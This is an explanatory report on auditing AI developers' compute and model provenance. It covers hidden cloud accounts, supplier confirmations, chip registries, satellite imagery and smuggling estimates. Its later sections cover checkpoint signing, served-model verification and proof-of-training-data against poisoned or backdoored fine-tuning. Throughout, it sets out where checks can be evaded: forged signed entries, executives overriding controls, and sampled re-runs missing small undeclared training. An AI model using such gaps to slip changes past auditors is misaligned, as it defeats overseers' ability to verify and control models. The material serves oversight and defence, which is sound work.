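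Network logs also miss work done on personal devices outside the company's network. For that reason, the New Zealand government's *Identify shadow cloud in your organisation* (Digital.govt.nz) warns that a one-off search is unlikely to find every service in use. It recommends continuous monitoring, which is more likely to catch a service that people normally use at home but occasionally open at work.

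Job-scheduler logs can also help an auditor find missing clusters. A scheduler queues jobs and assigns them to chips, so its log covers only the machines connected to it, but those jobs often refer to files or accounts outside those machines. The auditor should follow up any job that loaded a checkpoint that no job in any of the logs produced, or that copied its results to a storage account missing from the inventory.

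Researchers also use experiment-tracking software, which records the settings and results of training runs on any machine that has it installed, and sometimes the machine's name. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to compile their list of models from experiment trackers and model registries, then check it against code repositories, release systems and job logs. An auditor looking for compute can use the same records to try to establish where each run took place. The tracker will miss runs by anyone who turned it off, and a job started directly on a machine may bypass the scheduler and so be missing from the job logs.

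### Estimating what the searches missed

An auditor can estimate the total number of accounts from two lists of them, using the same arithmetic ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many have marks. Accounts that appear on both lists correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

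Suppose finance records reveal 180 accounts, network records reveal 150, and 135 appear in both. The network search found 135 of the 180 accounts on the finance list, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the accounts that exist, its 150 accounts must be 75% of the total. The total is therefore 200. This is called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

total = 180 × 150 / 135 = 200

The two lists together hold 180 + 150 − 135 = 195 different accounts, so about five are on neither list. The 95% range for that estimate is roughly zero to ten.

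The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an account's presence in one does not affect its chance of appearing in the other. Ordinary purchasing can break this assumption. If the IT department sets up a network connection whenever finance approves a contract, the same accounts will tend to appear on both lists, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If one search instead tends to miss the accounts that the other finds most easily, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

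The other assumption is that a given search is equally likely to find every account. Imagine a developer with 100 accounts bought centrally and 100 opened by individual teams. Each of two searches finds 90% of the central accounts but only 30% of the team accounts, so each finds 120. The overlap is 81 central accounts and 9 team accounts, 90 in all, so the estimated total is 120 × 120 / 90 = 160. The two lists together contain 150 accounts, so the auditor would expect to be missing 10 when the true number is 50.

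Estimating the two groups separately solves the problem in this example, giving 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 central accounts and 30 × 30 / 9 = 100 team accounts. An auditor can do this only for kinds of account that appear on the lists.

Deliberate concealment breaks both assumptions. Someone hiding an account has reason to keep it out of both the finance and network records, so an account missing from one is more likely to be missing from the other. A hidden account is also much less likely to be found than an ordinary one. Suppose the developer in the first example had another 20 accounts that employees paid for privately and used only from home. These would appear in neither set of records, so the counts would still be 180, 150 and 135, and the estimate would still be 200.

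Poor matching can also distort the estimate. If the auditor fails to recognise 10 of the shared accounts because the invoices carry a reseller's reference number, the overlap falls to 125 and the estimate rises to 216. Checking for duplicates first can save the auditor from searching for accounts that may not exist.

Used carefully, the method gives a rough estimate of how many accounts people have forgotten to report. An estimate of 40 missing accounts would be a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of zero would be almost no evidence that nobody had hidden any.

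### What the compute register should contain

The developer's original inventory had 160 accounts, and the searches found 195. Most of the additions will probably have innocent explanations. NCSC's *Shadow IT*, which covers technology that staff use without the organisation's knowledge, says this use is rarely malicious and gives the example of software developers testing in unmanaged cloud accounts. NCSC advises against blaming staff, because blame will make their colleagues reluctant to report their own workarounds. A developer could let employees register forgotten accounts without penalty before the auditor starts tracing payments.

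The result should be a register with an entry for each cluster and account. The AWS export is a useful starting point, but it does not show who pays, how many chips the account can use or what evidence supports the entry. The table shows three invented entries from a register for one calendar year.

| Field | Owned cluster | Team account | Research account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the hardware | Developer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
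| Payer | Developer | Developer, through a reseller | Nobody, because free credits covered it |
| Administrator | Infrastructure team | Head of the evaluation team | Researcher who left in June |
| Capacity | 4,096 chips | Up to 64 chips | Up to 8 chips |
| Period | All year | 3 February to 20 May | 11 to 29 April |
| Evidence | Delivery notes, serial numbers, job logs | Reseller's invoices, sign-on records, usage file | Network log, credit statement |

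A cloud provider's account number is a better identifier than the account's name, because teams change names and several accounts may be called "test". AWS never reuses the number of a permanently closed account, so the auditor can use account numbers to link AWS records from different years.

The register needs a cut-off date, which marks the end of the period it covers. The auditor should keep collecting evidence after that date, because invoices for earlier use may arrive late. A register for the year to 31 December might include evidence received up to the end of February.

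The auditor records anything they cannot match in a separate log, with the date, the source, the amount of money or compute involved and any explanation from staff. If two sources conflict, the PCAOB standard requires the auditor to do the work needed to resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Answers from company staff are not sufficient evidence by themselves. If an engineer says an unknown account was for testing software, the auditor should ask for the usage file or the test results before closing the item.

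The auditor should not offset unexplained items against each other. A surplus of 500 chip-hours on one cluster does not explain a shortage of 500 on another, even though the total balances. Items still unexplained at the end should stay in the log, where readers of the audit report can see them.

### Accounts that open and close between audits

An auditor who visits once a year may arrive too late to see some accounts. AWS keeps a closed member account in the administrator's list for up to 90 days, then removes it and deletes most of its contents. If a team closed its account on 30 December, an auditor who exported the list in April would not find the account, though the invoice should still be in the ledger.

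Quarterly exports could still miss some accounts. An account that opened and closed on 1 July could disappear from the list on 29 September, a day before the next export. Monthly exports would catch that account, but might miss one that left the organisation and kept running outside it. AWS recommends making a fresh export rather than relying on a saved one, which makes sense for getting current information. The auditor should also have the developer keep the old exports, because comparing them shows which accounts have gone.

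A continuous log is better still. According to AWS, CloudTrail, its service that records activity in an account, logs an event when an account closes. If the developer stores the log inside that account, AWS deletes the storage along with the account. The log can survive if the management account has set it up for the whole organisation and sends it to storage elsewhere. AWS notes that, before closing an account, users can delete a log they have set up. An optional feature produces an hourly file that records whether any logs were created, which could help an auditor spot a gap.

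NCSC recommends that tools record changes as they happen and that organisations register equipment before its first use. A developer could enforce registration by refusing to send weights to any account without a register entry. The register would then gain entries through ordinary work, but the rule would not stop someone who found another way to copy the weights.

These records do not require an auditor to be present all year. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss options from annual audits to continuous auditing, and warn that more frequent audits create more work for development and safety teams. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would cover about three releases, and users might have had some of them for months before the auditor checked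 how the developer trained them. Automatic logging throughout the year, with a review before each major release, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Records in the developer's hands

The developer supplies all this evidence and could change it before handing it over. This problem is more serious for some records than others, because someone else keeps a counterpart to many of them.

| Developer's record | Counterpart elsewhere |
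|---|---|
| Invoices and payments | Records at the supplier and the bank |
| Leases | The other party's signed copy |
| Chip deliveries and serial numbers | Records at the seller, the carrier and sometimes the chip maker |
| Cloud account lists, usage and credits | The provider's own records |
| Logins to outside services | The service's access log |
| Firewall logs | Usually none for the full log, though the receiving service may have its own |
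| Job logs from an owned cluster | Usually none |
| The compute inventory | None |

The last three are the easiest to alter without leaving a trace. An administrator with full control of a cluster may be able to delete a line from its job log, and no outsider would have another copy. The developer can reduce this risk by sending each entry, as the system writes it, to storage that the cluster's administrators cannot change. An auditor who finds no such protection should give the log less weight.

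An auditor can detect an altered invoice or account list only by comparing it with the supplier's version. Cloud usage files need particular care because the developer can edit a spreadsheet after downloading it. Under a recent addition to the PCAOB standard, when a company gives auditors electronic information that came from an outside source, the auditors must understand how the company obtained and handled it. They must also test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that would prevent this. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). A compute auditor could meet the same standard by downloading the file directly from the provider with a read-only login, or by asking the provider to confirm the figures.

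Records from separate departments also offer fairly good protection against falsification by a single employee, because an engineer who can edit a job log probably cannot remove a payment from the ledger or a connection from the security team's firewall records. They offer less protection against senior executives, who could instruct several departments to leave something out. In that case, the auditor has to depend on the outside counterparts.

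Those counterparts are useful only if the auditor knows whom to ask. If someone deletes an invoice from a known supplier, the bank still has a record of the payment, which the auditor can trace to the supplier. But if somebody outside the company paid for an account and an employee used it only from home, the developer may have no record that names the provider.

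## What can cloud providers, chip sellers and satellite images confirm?

An auditor who suspects that a developer has altered an invoice or an account list can ask the supplier for its own version. Financial auditors call this external confirmation, and the international standard for it is ISA 505. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011), the New Zealand edition, defines it as evidence that a third party sends directly to the auditor in writing. A telephone answer does not qualify on its own, and the auditor has reason to doubt a reply that comes through the audited company.

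The auditor decides what to ask and whom to ask, checks the address and sends the request, because a developer that handled the correspondence itself could influence the answers. If the developer passes on an email in which its account manager at a cloud provider lists 12 accounts, the auditor can't tell whether somebody removed a thirteenth or the account manager looks after only those 12. Under the standard, the request should preferably go to someone who knows the subject, which at a cloud provider probably means the billing or compliance department.

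Managers can refuse to let the auditor write to a supplier. They often cite a legal dispute or a negotiation, and a developer renewing a compute contract could plausibly cite the negotiation. XRB requires the auditor to look for evidence that the reason is genuine and to seek the information another way. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must raise it with the people who oversee the company and decide how it affects the audit opinion.

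### Wording the request

An auditor can ask the supplier to reply in every case (a positive request) or only if it disagrees (a negative request). With a negative request, the auditor has to treat silence as agreement, even though the supplier may not have read the request. FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), a draft from the British audit regulator, prohibits negative requests.

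Even a positive request can produce a careless answer, because a busy clerk who reads "Please confirm that this customer has 12 accounts" may agree without checking. A blank request leaves the number out and asks the supplier to fill it in. Fewer suppliers reply because this takes more work, but it is worthwhile in a compute audit because the provider may list an account that is missing from the auditor's register. The request should cover closed accounts, free credits, every company in the developer's group, and any account registered with an email address at one of the developer's domains.

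Auditing standards differ on how much third-party confirmation proves about completeness. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the American standard, says confirmation can support the completeness of debts and unpaid bills. The FRC draft counts direct access to a third party's records through a web portal or software interface as a form of confirmation, but warns that an interface may give evidence of accuracy but not of completeness. These positions are compatible because a supplier answering a blank request can mention a debt that the company left out of its books, while a read-only login shows only the accounts it can open. An auditor who downloads usage files through such a login can trust the figures for known accounts but learns nothing about others.

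American auditors must either confirm cash that third parties hold for a company or check it directly at an outside source (Federal Register, 2023). The rule applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025 (PCAOB). A compute audit could similarly require auditors to confirm chip-hours with every cloud provider by default and justify leaving any out.

### What each supplier knows

| Supplier | What it could state | What it usually could not |
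|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Accounts, chips rented, dates, payer, credits used | The purpose of a job, or the customer behind a reseller |
| Chip or server seller | Models, quantities, serial numbers, delivery addresses | Where the chips went after a resale |
| Landlord | Tenant, dates, space and power leased | What the tenant installed |
| Power utility | Electricity used and the size of the connection | Which machines used it, or for what |
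| Lender | Loans, and the equipment that secures them | Equipment that the borrower rented or bought with cash |

A utility's figures can be quite specific. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a May 2025 announcement by the Memphis utility about xAI's Colossus site. The site was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from an existing substation and 142 from a new one, and xAI had asked for another 150.

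Suppliers rarely publish this much, and most owe their customers confidentiality. XRB notes that some will answer an auditor only if the request carries the client's authorisation. A developer can give that authorisation for its own accounts. Ideally, it would sign a single document at the start that covers any supplier the auditor chooses. If the developer approves letters one at a time, it learns where the auditor is looking and can object to a particular letter.

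The developer cannot waive confidentiality for a sister company, a reseller's other customers or an employee who rents chips privately. Suppose the auditor sent a cloud provider the names of the 80 employees who can copy the weights and asked whether any were customers. The provider would probably refuse, and the employees would have good reason to complain if it answered.

### Suppliers that the developer has not named

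If a developer names six cloud providers and all six confirm its accounts as listed, the auditor has good evidence about those six relationships. But the replies would be the same if the developer also had an account with a seventh provider that the auditor never wrote to.

The auditor can also write to other providers. A mailing list of 60 might include large cloud companies, specialist chip-rental firms and sellers on rental marketplaces, and a reply of "no such customer" from any of them would be useful. Auditors already make a similar request when they ask third parties to confirm that a contract has no side agreement (XRB).

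It is hard to judge how much reassurance 60 such replies should give. The 60 providers might own 95% of the world's rentable chips, but that doesn't make it 95% likely that a small hidden account is with one of them, because somebody who needs eight chips for a day has no reason to choose a provider by its size. The auditor would also have to write to resellers, because the providers usually cannot name the resellers' customers.

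### Know-your-customer checks

A provider can only report accounts that it can connect to the developer. Banks face a similar problem, and the law requires them to verify who their customers are and who owns or controls them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks for compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Providers would verify the identity of customers seeking very large amounts of compute, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The compute threshold would change over time so that the scheme covered only frontier development.

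Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which treats providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The paper gives providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against customers who break the rules. Record-keeping would help an auditor most. If a provider had established that an unfamiliar trading company belonged to a developer, a blank request about the developer could reveal that company's account. Baker and colleagues suggest that a duty to report would also help assign blame, since a provider that should have noticed a violation and did not report it may be complicit.

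The compute threshold is the weak point for this kind of audit. A scheme that covers only frontier-scale training would miss a 42-chip-hour run, but lowering the threshold to 42 chip-hours would bring in students and small start-ups. Basic identity checks on every customer would be more useful than detailed checks on a few large ones, though the provider's files would still list an employee who passed the check under their own name as a private individual.

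In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal rested partly on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. As proposed, the rule would not have covered an American developer or its American staff.

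### Chip registries and location checks

Inspectors could also track AI chips from the plants that make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this over searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting there. Searching is harder because there are tens of thousands of data centres, most hold no AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

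Under a chip registry, each data centre operator would record the chips it owns and where they are, and a seller would update the entry when it sold chips. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year. They give the same rating to inspections in which officials count chips and match their identifiers. But nobody has centrally tracked the millions of chips already in use, so a registry would start with large gaps.

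A location check would let an inspector confirm an entry without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but nothing can make it appear closer. Several servers in different places narrow the area, although the result is still imprecise.

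Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible too, but expect it to take two to four years. The main difficulty is protecting the key, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer in the chip's place. The method also requires the chip to be online.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export, starting within six months of enactment, and would make exporters report signs of diversion. The bill and the customer-identification rule were both proposals at those dates, so an auditor should check what is in force before relying on either.

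Both tools deal with where a chip is and who owns it. If an employee rents 20 chips from a registered provider, the chips stay at their registered location and still belong to their recorded owner, so the location check gives no warning.

### How researchers rate the search for undeclared clusters

Baker and colleagues sort the methods for finding undeclared clusters, their subgoal 2.B, into main and supplementary ones. The main methods are those for which they could think of a plausible defence against every evasion they had identified:

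- Following chips from the factory to their destruction. Inspectors would check random samples, perhaps with exemptions for small users.
- Locking chips or servers so that they refuse to run unapproved work. This faces severe security problems that nobody has solved.
- Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. These are simple and have precedents, but their effectiveness is unclear.
- National intelligence, which may work without the other side's cooperation and is similarly uncertain.

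They class satellite images, public information, suppliers' documents, site inspections and financial audits as supplementary, because each is either narrow in scope or can clearly be evaded. These methods can still make the main ones more effective. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might need one of the few contractors experienced in such work, whose employees could then reveal the project.

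Scher and Thiergart rate satellite imagery as highly feasible within a year, by which they mean that a government could use the method, but they doubt that it would find much. They expect that images would rarely distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and that searching for secret sites is unlikely to be an important part of a verification system. They think the search might work if the sites of concern held more than 50,000 chips.

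Both groups were thinking of governments that might spend billions on evasion. A company has fewer ways to falsify customs records or silence a utility, so suppliers' documents and financial audits deserve more trust in a company audit than these ratings suggest.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A hidden fine-tuning run might need only one person, which would make whistleblowing less likely to expose it.

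### How much of the world's AI compute outsiders can see

Epoch AI runs the largest public effort to count AI data centres from outside. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's processing power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is estimated from chip sales.

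Coverage in Epoch AI's database has grown quickly. In November 2025 it held 13 American sites, and *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that they had about 15% of the computing power chip makers had delivered, or 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. In September 2026, *AI data centers* put the share at 44%, across 86 sites. The database now lists 96.

Press accounts disagree about what the 15% figure means. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly described it as the share of the world's AI compute that the database covered, but TechSpot reported it as the share that remained hidden. TechSpot's readers would have concluded that outsiders could see 85% of that compute, not 15%.

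The 54% now missing from the database is not all hidden either. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, leaves out most that opened before 2024 and is still extending its coverage outside the United States.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database, then uses satellite images to locate and measure it. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident when they are already searching the area for another one. In Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of a Meta data centre.

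Cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate how much power the computers use. Permits for the generators provide a check. For one site in Abilene, Texas, six separate estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

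An estimate of a site's computing power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Within that range, a site that uses 100 megawatts could appear to use anywhere from 71 to 140. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the ratio at Colossus 1, an underestimate of 29 megawatts would miss about 20,000 chips, even at a site whose location is well known.

Amazon's standard buildings are harder to measure because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that its search may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 chips. Even with a perfect estimate of a site's capacity, Epoch AI often can't tell which companies rent the chips, because rental agreements are frequently secret.

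### Checking companies' claims from above

FAS used satellite and aerial images to test what two companies had disclosed. The first case was a 100-megawatt data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement supports this. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows bare earth where part of the foundation should have been, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the planned opening was also delayed, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for an initial phase.

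The second case was xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and an October satellite image shows 12, fewer than the 15 it was by then permitted to run. FAS also compared Epoch AI's power estimates for the site, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, with the published figure of 300.

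These cases are good evidence that images can expose a false or premature statement about a known site, but weaker evidence that they can find an unknown one. FAS concludes that satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations aren't already known, or to following what happens in them after construction. It looked mainly at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. The FAS report's author had also worked on Epoch AI's image analysis, so the report is not a fully independent test of that method.

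Images are probably most useful to an auditor for checking a developer's dates. If the developer says a cluster did not exist until June, but its cooling units were running in February, the developer has four months of possible use to explain. Ordinary photographs can show that the equipment was installed, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish when a site began operating.

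### Estimating how many chips have disappeared

Epoch AI also estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 and deliberately kept out of official records, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways. For the supply-side estimate, it compiled indictments and press investigations that described about 282,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate channels. It lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the demand-side estimate, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It then added an allowance for buyers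 who did not use dealers, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the supply side.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and reporters have noticed 25% of diverted compute. Its main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. If the detected total were 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

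The agreement between the two directions is encouraging but not strong confirmation. Some of the same cases contribute to both, and Epoch AI notes that averaging the two narrows the final range.

The estimate suggests that hundreds of thousands of chips can leave the channels that regulators monitor, despite export licences and serial numbers, but it doesn't locate any of them. One case in the supply-side list involved a college student and six chips, so small quantities are sometimes detected, but nobody knows how many similar cases are missing from the list.

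### Detection by size

The table compares three kinds of unlisted compute at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A site with 50,000 chips needs about 70 megawatts. A group of 300 chips needs 0.4 megawatts and might cost $9 million to buy, at $30,000 per chip. Eight chips running for a day use about 270 kilowatt-hours and cost $576 to rent, at $3 per chip-hour.

| Method | Site with 50,000 chips | 300 chips in an existing building | Eight rented chips for a day |
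|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Probably, but not who uses it | No | No |
| Power utility's reply | Yes, if it supplies the site | Only within the building's total | No |
| Seller's reply | Yes, if the auditor asks the right seller | Yes, if the auditor asks the right seller | No |
| Landlord's or lender's reply | Probably | Possibly | No |
| Chip registry or location check | Yes | Yes, unless small owners are exempt | Finds the provider's chips, not the customer |
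| Know-your-customer reports | Yes, if rented | Depends on the threshold | Probably not |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Good chance | Some chance | Little chance if one person did it |
| Cloud provider's reply | Yes, if rented there | Yes, if rented there | Yes, if the provider can connect the account to the developer |

Outside methods work well together to detect a large site. Even if satellite analysts missed it, the developer would have to keep the chip seller, the landlord, the utility and hundreds of workers from mentioning it.

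Satellite images wouldn't show the 300 chips. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the rules for its separate database of chip clusters, sets a minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents for systems built after 2024, so a cluster of 300 H100s wouldn't qualify even if somebody reported it. Confirmation letters are the best method here because the seller, and usually an insurer or a lender, will have a record of who made the $9 million purchase.

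Eight 80-gigabyte chips don't have enough memory to fully fine-tune the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, but they can train a small add-on to it. In a day they provide 192 chip-hours, enough for six attempts at 28 chip-hours each. Of the evidence in the table, only the cloud provider's account and billing records would identify this customer. If the account is in the developer's name, a blank request to that provider should reveal it. If an employee opened it privately with a provider nobody has named, the auditor won't know where to send the request, and the developer's authorisation would not entitle the provider to answer it.

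## Can an auditor check what enters the model instead of finding every cluster?

An employee who privately rents eight chips for a day may be impossible to find from outside the company. But whatever they train there cannot affect the developer's users until it gets into the model those users talk to. An auditor could therefore watch the ways into the model and worry less about where training took place. The argument for doing so has three premises:

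- Hidden training matters only if its result reaches the deployed model.
- A result can reach the model only as weights, as a smaller add-on to the weights, as training data, or through another component that shapes the model, such as a reward model.
- The developer can record and check everything that arrives in these forms.

If all three are true, undeclared compute does little harm even if nobody ever finds it.

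The first premise holds only if "deployed" covers every copy in use, including those that cloud companies serve. Developers' internal agents write code and help train later models, so an altered internal model could do damage even if it had no customers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on agreements between rival states, suggests a rule requiring approval before any deployment, even inside the company.

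In the second premise, "another component" includes many things. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the training favours answers that score highly. A biased reward model could therefore instil a loyalty in the model being trained, even though users never interact with the reward model itself. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security nonprofit, also lists human-feedback data, system prompts and the settings of AI agents as things that shape behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne add the filters that remove harmful training data, because someone who swaps in a weaker filter can let poisoned data through.

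The third premise is the most doubtful today. In a January 2026 note that it called rough, Forethought suspected that frontier developers did not yet reliably stop people from replacing a widely used model with a different one. If so, someone could swap in a secretly fine-tuned copy without hiding anything in the training data. Forethought considered it more likely than not that developers would be tracking all their training data by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because AI could speed up the engineering.

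### Custody of weights and the chain of checkpoints

Custody of the weights means knowing where every copy is, who can read it and who can replace it. Restricting who can read the weights makes it harder to take a copy for training elsewhere, and restricting who can replace them makes it harder to bring the retrained copy back, even if the copy was taken long ago. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each deployment, and that someone independent confirm that the model going into service matches an approved checkpoint. A log should record who approved each deployment, what tests they ran and how they meant the model to behave. OWASP also recommends that different people write, review and deploy each change.

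A signed chain of checkpoints extends this record back to the start of training. If a developer trains a base model, fine-tunes it, applies reinforcement learning and then compresses the result for customers, each of the four checkpoints gets a register entry. The entry contains the checkpoint's hash, the hash of the checkpoint before it, and references to the data, code and settings used to produce one from the other. The person or system responsible signs the entry with a cryptographic key, so nobody else can alter it unnoticed. If someone later replaces the fine-tuned checkpoint with one from a private account, its hash will not match the one recorded in the next entry.

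Someone with a signing key could still bring in an outside checkpoint by signing an entry that falsely attributes it to declared training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that hashes cannot expose this because training involves randomness, so an outsider cannot repeat the run and check that the hashes match. An auditor then has to trust whoever signs the record, and an attacker who controls the signing system or the training environment can produce a valid record for a poisoned run.

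Steps such as preparing data, converting files and compressing weights can give identical results every time, so the same paper suggests that an auditor repeat them and compare hashes. In the example, this would show whether the compressed model came from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, even though the two have different hashes. Only the training steps would still depend on the signature.

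Senior executives are harder to guard against because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls. Cankaya suggests that developers send hashes of all checkpoints, and of the training data used between them, to at least one independent body, which would not see the contents. An executive could not then rewrite an entry without being noticed, but could still have someone sign a false one.

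### Matching the served model to the audited one

The auditor also needs to know that customers get the model at the end of the chain. Comparing hashes works only if the server reports its weights accurately. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have the hardware enforce the check.

An auditor can also rerun a sample of recorded requests through the audited weights and compare the answers with the originals. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that outputs on Nvidia chips can be identical down to the last bit if the software avoids floating-point atomic functions. The operator must also record the chip model, the exact weights served, how it split the model across chips, and the software versions. If an answer differs, either the weights or one of the records is wrong. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough to check a sample, however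 large the service.

Random checks work best against changes that affect many answers. If a fraction p of answers came from a different model, the chance that k random checks would include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching misreporting in 0.1% of records. If an altered model answered only one request in a million, the same checks would have a 0.3% chance of catching it. The auditor should therefore also compare hashes on every server, because a model that answers very few customers still has to run on a server.

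### Re-running declared training

An auditor can test a signed entry by repeating some of the training it describes. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that a developer commit to its training batches by hashing them, and that a verifier later choose which ones to check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed logging snapshots of the weights during large training runs and requiring the developer to explain how it produced each one.

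Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper way. They introduced the term proof-of-training-data for a procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a set of weights. Their version has four steps:

1. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that leads to the same final weights.
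2. The developer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to the auditor with the data, code and settings.
3. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint "remembers" the data that came just before it. A model usually makes smaller errors on text it has recently seen than on text held back from training. If that advantage is missing, the checkpoint probably did not come from the declared data.
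4. The auditor retrains suspicious segments and measures how far the result is from the declared checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

When run on 1% of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tried them mainly on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. In one experiment, they added 5% undeclared data, taken from computer code, to one segment. The memory test missed it because an auditor cannot test for data they do not know about. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it revealed the difference.

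That result gives only limited assurance that an auditor would detect a secret loyalty. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and cannot yet detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. It can also miss attacks that change the weights only slightly.

A later paper, *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), addresses some of these weaknesses by checking individual training steps and retraining only the model's last layers. This check can be three times as fast as the original step. In most of the models tested, it could detect a batch in which about 10% of the examples were poisoned. The tested models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, the auditor needed the same hardware as the developer, and the method works poorly with LoRA, a common way of training a small add-on.

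Two proposals make it harder to fit undeclared training between the checks. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to one sequence of saved states, and each interval starts at the state where the previous one ended, leaving no gap. In *SciCheck* (2026), the checker selects segments using random numbers generated only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. The developer then keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest, so it never stores more than one pass through the data plus those segments. That would ease the storage problem Banerjee and Aarne raised.

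Random selection is still likely to miss small changes. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor re-runs 20. If 100 segments contain undeclared data, the auditor has about an 88% chance of selecting at least one of them. If only one segment does, the chance is 2%.

Fine-tuning runs, however, are often short enough to repeat in full. Re-running every segment of the 42-chip-hour run described earlier would cost another $126. An auditor could therefore sample the months of base training and repeat all the fine-tuning that followed. Reinforcement learning would be harder to check. Repeating the 61,440-chip-hour run mentioned earlier would cost about $123,000, and Choi and colleagues' method does not cover it because the model generates much of the training data during the run.

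Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared data produced the weights. If that data was poisoned, the auditor will reproduce the poisoned model.

### Recording traffic into and out of a cluster

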